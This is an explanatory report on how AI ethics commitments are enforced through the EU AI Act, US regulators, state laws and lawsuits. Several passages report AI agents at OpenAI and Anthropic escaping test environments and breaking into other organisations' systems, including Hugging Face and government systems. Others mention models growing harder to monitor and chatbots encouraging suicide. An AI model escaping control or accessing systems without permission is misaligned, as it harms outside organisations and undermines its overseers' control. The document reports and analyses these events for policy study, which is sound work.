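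Companies can also lose expertise. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its whole ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it was investing more in the work overall. Even if so, a central office that writes rules does not replace people who work out with designers what the rules mean for a particular product.

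In the second case, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year plan, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised computing power. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups and continued to work on safety.

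### Is it ethics washing?

An overworked team without training would leave the same gap between promise and practice as a cynical one, so these gaps alone do not prove the ethics washing that critics see in them.

The strongest evidence that a commitment was for show would be internal documents, such as a message in which managers announce a programme they have already decided not to fund. A commitment was also probably for show if the companies that signed it behaved no differently afterwards from similar companies that did not. Lobbying can provide evidence too, since a company that promises outside testing and then opposes a law requiring it at least needs to explain why.

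Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2019 and 2024, that describe organisations adopting fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Staff in several other studies worried that their own evaluations were now done for show. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. For well over a year, eight of the companies that signed the commitments at Seoul had the benefit of signing without publishing the framework they had promised, although some may simply have lacked the staff.

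Other evidence counts against the general charge that companies care only about appearances. OpenAI shelved a model weeks before its release, and Microsoft retired features it was already selling in its face-analysis service. A company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to do either. Much of the fairness testing that staff describe also happens out of public view, so it would do little for a company's reputation.

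Many companies probably fall between sincerity and fraud. Deng and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for rules, committees and paperwork that satisfy a requirement without changing what the organisation does. They borrow the idea from legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to discrimination law. Employers set up personnel procedures, which courts came to accept as evidence of good faith even where treatment of workers had not changed. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and the people filling in an impact assessment may believe in it even though it doesn't change the launch date. Symbolic compliance is harder to detect than plain ethics washing because the company can produce the paperwork when outsiders ask for it.

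Defenders of public promises reply that even an insincere promise is useful, because other people can hold the company to it. The evidence partly supports them. Many staff in the United States and Britain told researchers that they first took responsible AI seriously when their employer introduced a policy on it. An engineer can also quote a policy when arguing with a manager. Researchers could count the missing Seoul frameworks only because the companies had promised to publish them. Journalists could ask what had happened to OpenAI's 20% because OpenAI had named a figure. In the United States, regulators can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception.

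The reply works much better for specific promises than for vague ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the 12 frameworks published after Seoul against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. The larger problem was that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company interested only in appearances would choose vague promises, because they earn it some trust without giving critics a way to show that it broke them.

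As a fairly easy remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing a commitment, stating what they did about each point and whether they would have done it anyway. For the Joint Commitment signed at the White House in September 2026, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

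## How the European Union enforces its AI rules

A company that breaks the European Union's AI Act could have to pay hundreds of millions of euros or take its model off the European market, whereas there is no stated penalty for ignoring the Joint Commitment that companies signed at the White House. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and also binds companies based outside the EU that sell AI there. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued.

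### Four sets of rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some practices outright, including the use of AI to manipulate people in harmful ways or exploit their vulnerabilities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to add bans on systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The added bans apply to apps built to make such images, and also to ordinary image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the developer has no adequate safeguards.

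The second set of rules covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use. These include the hiring tool and systems that score people for credit or assess their claims for benefits. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also be high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it.

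Transparency rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The phone company's chatbot must tell customers that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must put machine-readable marks in the output, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. AI can still do harm when it is labelled. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), points out that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot.

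The last set of rules covers general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm that could spread through many products, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

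These risks include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track the last two, so the law requires more than the company promised in that framework.

A developer can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

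### From principles to articles

Three principles that appear in most voluntary commitments became the following duties for high-risk systems.

| Principle | Articles | What the developer must do | What the deployer must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight | 14 and 26 | Build the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Give the job to people with the training and authority to do it |
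| Transparency | 13 and 26 | Supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits | Tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them |
| Safety | 9, 15 and 26 | Look for foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the result | Monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may be dangerous |

The articles divide the work between the developer of the hiring tool and the retailer, a division that many guidelines left open. Article 86 also lets a rejected applicant ask the retailer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affected them.

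But some of the Act's wording is still loose. It requires that a person be able to override the ranking, but not that the recruiter read all 360 applications below the cutoff. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number.

Article 27 makes the impact assessment a legal duty for some deployers. Before using a high-risk system, they have to write down whom it will affect, how it could harm those people's fundamental rights, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. A benefits agency or a bank that scores borrowers would have to do this. The retailer probably would not, since the duty mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers.

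The Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the national authority. The results will therefore have a reader outside the organisation, which most internal impact assessments lack.

### The timetable and the delay

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
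| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers to enforce those duties; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; machine-readable marks for systems already on sale in August |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit; fundamental rights impact assessments |
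| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The rules for hiring tools were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them by 16 months. The legislators did this mainly because technical standards were late, as were the national arrangements for supervising and certifying high-risk systems. According to the amending law, these delays together made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

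The first reason is somewhat convincing. Standards are supposed to specify how the developer of the hiring tool should measure accuracy and what records will satisfy an inspector. Without them, a careful developer could spend a lot of money on tests that turn out to be the wrong ones. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also names the standards as a major cause of the delay.

Digital rights groups, including the European network EDRi, opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law as a retreat from protecting people's rights. Job applicants, who did nothing to cause the delay, will wait longer for the Act's protection. Companies had known the main duties since 2024, even if the details were missing.

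The delay will also have effects after December 2027. Orrick explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A developer that starts selling its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the retailer's tool has no such deadline. The amending law states that the changes do not reduce the level of protection, but that is hard to accept for the people these older systems will assess.

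The amendments also softened a duty that already applied. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. However, the amendments let more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, if this is strictly necessary and the organisations protect the data. This eases the conflict between privacy and fairness testing, though it does not require anyone to test for bias.

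### The enforcement ladder

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges about how a developer meets its duties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If these do not settle its concerns, it has formal powers:

1. It can request information and documents.
2. It can demand access to the model and evaluate it.
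3. It can require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk.
4. In serious cases, it can have the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can impose a fine without waiting for the other steps to fail. It can also fine a developer that gives false information or refuses access to its model. If a company does not answer a first request, the Commission can issue a second one that carries the threat of a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

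For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the cap is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, because that is more than €15 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the cap is €15 million. That could exceed a small developer's entire annual revenue, although any fine has to be proportionate.

The company with €20 billion in turnover takes in €600 million about every 11 days. If it expected a new model to earn several billion, it might accept even the maximum fine as a business cost. Losing access to the European market would do it more damage, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent for the largest developers. That power is also harder to use, because hospitals, banks and retailers that had built products on the model would lose it too.

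Banned practices carry a higher maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some went to developers of the most advanced models. The Office asked these developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published a summary of their training data with little detail, or none, a year after the duty to publish one began to apply to new models.

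The next requests concerned incidents during the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, which became public in October.

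The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk adds that the Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has therefore not found that either company broke the Act. A request for information is the lowest formal step, so some press reports overstate how far the process has gone by calling it an "investigation".

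A formal case could fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption would be harder to rely on if a model involved was already on the market at the time.

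If the lawyers' doubts prove right, the Act has a serious gap. A model that can attack other organisations may do so during testing, before anyone decides to sell it, and cause the same harm as one already on sale.

### Who does the work

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official gave Soares a similar figure of 38 for the AI safety team, and said the compliance team had 34 people and the whole office 145. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

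The compliance team has 34 people, about one for each company the office questioned on copyright in August. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, argues that such a small office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. That makes sense for addressing the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, but the office would have less time for smaller developers that ignore the copyright rules.

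Political pressure could also affect how readily the Commission uses its powers. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

National authorities will supervise most hiring tools. The AI Office supervises a tool when the same company developed both the tool and the model inside it. If a start-up builds its tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model. An unfair ranking of job applicants could then involve two regulators, each with only part of the evidence.

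Some member states were slow to set up these national authorities, which they had to name by 2 August 2025. The amending law gives these delays as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A year after the deadline, the European Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement would depend on authorities that were "properly designated and adequately resourced". An applicant in a country without a working authority has rights under the Act but no specialist regulator to enforce them.

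### An older law at work

Data protection law gives some idea of what happens after a European regulator issues a fine. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers any AI company that uses personal data about people in the EU.

In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million. Clearview had copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them, and sold a service that identifies a person from a picture. The authority threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

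The fine legally stands, and the authority says Clearview lost the right to appeal because it did not lodge an objection. But the money is hard to collect, because a company without European offices or customers has little there for a regulator to seize. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, arguing that the company had disregarded European regulators' decisions.

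The AI Act's penalties should work better against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have many European customers to lose, than the GDPR's did against Clearview. But a developer that sells nothing in Europe could ignore both laws.

### Relying on companies' own word

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, several AI safety campaign groups and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in evaluations.

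The description is largely accurate. A developer calculates for itself whether it has passed 10^25 operations, runs most of the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most developers of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring will also certify their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Some can declare that their system is not high-risk, though a tool that ranks people could not use this exemption because it profiles them. The law firm VdA suggests that the Act's fines are high because so many of its obligations are self-regulatory.

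Most tax systems depend on self-declaration, and they work tolerably well because the authorities check some returns and punish false ones. Under the AI Act, regulators can likewise examine a model directly and fine a company for giving the AI Office false information, a legal risk the company does not take when it exaggerates in a blog post. Employees can also report violations through a confidential channel.

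The Act does not yet have a record of independent checks. The steps made public so far are requests for documents, so the office has mostly asked companies for more of their own accounts. The criticism would be much weaker if the office evaluated a frontier model itself and compared the results with the developer's. A few dozen staff could probably do that for a handful of models a year, though not for every new version.

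Companies, by contrast, complain that the Act demands too much. Legislators partly accepted this complaint when they amended the Act. Small firms can now use a simplified quality management system, and firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue or assets get some of the same relief. The complaint is most convincing for start-ups as small as the one Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied.

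It is much less convincing for frontier developers. They have already promised to test their models, let in outside evaluators and monitor use after release, so a large part of what the law adds is a duty to keep those promises and answer questions about them. Smaller companies do not all want a weaker regulator either. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, criticised Europe's "silence" after OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face. Finished standards would help these companies most, because even a simplified form is hard to fill in when nobody has settled what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

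## How regulators and courts enforce responsibility in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, so its regulators and courts mostly apply older laws on consumer protection, discrimination and negligence. Several states and New York City have passed narrower AI laws, and in 2026 the federal government began to intervene in the release of frontier models.

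### From promise to deception

American law does not generally require companies to keep voluntary commitments. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and important enough to affect their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Most states have similar laws.

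Suppose the developer of the hiring tool says on its website that an independent auditor tests every version for bias, and the retailer buys the tool partly for that reason. Although nothing required the developer to hire an auditor, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive if no auditor has seen the last three versions. A vague statement that the developer "cares deeply about fairness" would have carried little risk, so the law gives companies a reason to keep specific promises but also a reason to avoid making them.

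The FTC accused Cox Media Group and two other firms of making false claims about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service. It finished the deception case in August 2026 and required the firms to pay $930,000 in total (FTC, 2026).

### The Rite Aid case

The FTC can also act when a company has made no promises, because Section 5 bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid relied mainly on the company's lack of safeguards, though the agency also charged it with violating a 2010 data security order.

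According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality ones from security cameras and employees' phones. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees acting on these matches followed customers, searched them, called the police or accused them of theft in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

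Rite Aid allegedly skipped most of the steps a careful deployer would take. It did not ask its suppliers whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy, and it did not track false matches after launch. A later version let employees report bad matches and required them to do so, but the company did not make sure that they did.

The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If the company later uses a similar system, it must tell customers, investigate their complaints and reply in writing. Having to delete algorithms would hurt an AI developer far more than a pharmacy, because a model may be the most valuable thing the developer owns.

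Rite Aid paid no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had "eliminated one of the commission's best tools for obtaining monetary relief". The settlement came three years after the company stopped using the system, and gave nothing to the customers whom employees had falsely accused. Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last stores in 2025, less than halfway through the ban.

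### How active the FTC is now

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) recent record on AI is mixed. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). That December it cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, because it said the order burdened AI innovation.

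In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The confirmation came a day after President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, and Duball notes that the FTC was not among them.

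On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. It wants records of security incidents and safeguards, and the companies' marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told customers with what it did. The agency also plans to make executives testify.

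These demands can lead to a lawsuit, but the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that AI firms are trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

### California's SB 53

California has gone further by requiring frontier developers to publish commitments that the state can enforce. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

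These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They can still weaken their promises, as OpenAI and Google have done, but they must now publish any significant change to the framework within 30 days and justify it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on their risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played in them.

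California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes, so the fine alone will not deter it unless there are many violations, though bad publicity and a court case might.

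*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) presents California's law as a response to the worry that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The paper acknowledges that California still has to improve its ability to check this evidence and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

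The second problem became obvious just over six months after the law took effect, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Most of the incidents that must be reported under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers the gap in SB 53 a mistake.

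The protection for employees is also narrow, mainly covering staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the problem to late amendments that narrowed who qualifies.

No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments. This complaint would be a natural first case because the attorney general could settle much of it by checking what the company had published.

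California has instead pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and demanded evidence from the company in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports the main allegations: that OpenAI had deficient safety procedures, tested a product known to be dangerous without oversight, and misled the public. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

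A year earlier, Bonta had taken a softer line. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that, after parents sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, he spoke to the company's chief executive and said he was "encouraged" by its response.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

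In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI systems. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. After industry objected, legislators postponed the law to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The narrower replacement, due to start in January 2027, drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and concentrates on telling people about automated decisions and letting them correct errors and ask for human review.

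State laws also face federal resistance. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Adjusting the hiring tool's rankings to reduce discrimination might then satisfy a state law but expose the developer to a federal case. The proposal seems to assume that the unadjusted rankings are accurate, which is doubtful if the tool learned from managers who underrated women.

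Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the FTC should return to protecting consumers. In any case, a company that tells buyers how and why it adjusts its rankings would be hard to accuse of deception.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring tools is a good test of whether disclosure rules work, because researchers and government auditors have both examined it. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not require the tool to pass the audit, but is meant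 to encourage employers to use fairer tools so they can avoid publishing bad results.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (less than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

That does not prove that 95% broke the law, because some of them probably used no automated tool and others could decide that the law did not apply to theirs. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached on other grounds. The retailer whose recruiter reads only the top 40 applications would probably be covered. If the recruiter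 also glanced at the other 360, the retailer might argue that the ranking was one factor among several and publish nothing.

An outsider cannot tell an employer that uses no tool from one that has exempted itself or one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above the four-fifths mark, possibly because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

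In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

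Few people complained, which is unsurprising because a rejected applicant who does not know that an employer used a tool has no reason to look for its audit. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, but each day of use can count as a separate violation.

This is strong evidence against disclosure rules that let companies decide in private whether the rules apply to them and that rely on complaints for enforcement. It does not show that audits are useless, since so few employers published one. A better rule would require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a hiring tool and to explain any exemption it claims. A false statement could then be the basis of a deception case.

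### Federal action in 2026

President Trump opposes broad AI regulation, and the companies' Joint Commitment is voluntary, but his administration has used existing powers forcefully. In June 2026 he signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models for testing up to 30 days before release. Under its terms, the order creates no licensing requirement.

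On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. These controls let the government restrict which technologies companies supply to foreigners, so a company that offers a model online worldwide cannot easily ignore them. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the resulting system as licensing in practice.

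The episode shows that the federal government can take a frontier model off the market within days, which the EU has not yet done. But a company cannot prepare for a test without knowing the pass mark, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November. A licensing law would at least set out the criteria and a way to appeal.

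After Anthropic's AI accessed government systems, the administration's new AI task force announced in October that all AI companies must immediately report and repair such incidents. Curi calls this an industry-wide mandate, though it is unclear what law would let the task force punish a company that ignored it.

Congress could supply that authority but has not agreed on how. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended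 actions harm outsiders. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state and local laws on the development of AI models. If Congress displaced SB 53 before a federal regulator was ready, frontier developers would temporarily face fewer legal requirements than they do now, although companies have a fair argument that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

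### Suing for harm

People harmed by AI can also sue. In a typical American case over a dangerous product, they have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that the product was defective or the company careless, that this caused the harm, and that they suffered damage that a court can compensate.

Simple cases can succeed quickly. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The case was simple because the airline plainly owed its customer a duty, a screenshot recorded the false statement, Moffatt had relied on it when he bought the tickets, and his loss was the difference in price. A phone company would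 face a similar case if its chatbot cancelled a customer's contract by mistake.

Responsibility for a death is much harder to enforce. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had ties to the company.

The first difficulty was establishing a legal duty, because courts have often been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. The companies also argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

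To prove a defect, Garcia first had to establish that the app was a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and ladders. Judge Conway allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. A claimant usually also has to show that a safer design was feasible. This is difficult with AI because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the company may have changed the model since, and the company holds the test results.

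Causation is even harder to prove. Logs record what the chatbot wrote, which is more evidence than most claimants have, but nobody can test whether a boy would have lived without it. Suicide usually has several causes, and the defence will point to the others. A rejected job applicant has a similar problem, because the retailer might have hired someone else even if the ranking had been fair.

Damage is easy to identify after a death, though no sum makes up for it. When a hiring tool or chatbot does a little harm to each of thousands of people, few will find it worth suing alone. A class action, in which one case covers everyone with the same complaint, can help, but only if their claims are similar enough. A company that caused a catastrophe, meanwhile, might be unable to pay for the damage.

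Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement spared the families a trial, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death, so families who sue later have little in it to rely on.

Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. They accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot encourages suicide, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan attacks. OpenAI responded that its protections for young users lead the industry. Consumer protection law lets the states argue that OpenAI misled the public about safety, which may be easier to prove than that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Dozens of private suits against the company are also pending.

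### The Hugging Face lawsuit

A newer question is whether a company is responsible for what its AI agents do without instructions. It arises in a lawsuit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Duball calls the case a class action, but Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which quotes the complaint, describes LASST as suing over its own injury. LASST seeks no damages, only court orders, including a ban on OpenAI knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, directly or through agents.

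Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability in California by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. The state's computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access, so LASST must show that OpenAI knew enough to meet that standard, though not that the agents knew what they were doing. In its complaint, LASST points out that OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

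LASST also has to show that the attack injured LASST itself, because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not sued. LASST argues that its staff had to divert dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's highest court accepted a comparable argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives this one some support. But LASST studies AI risks, so it will have trouble proving that briefing people about one diverted staff from their normal work.

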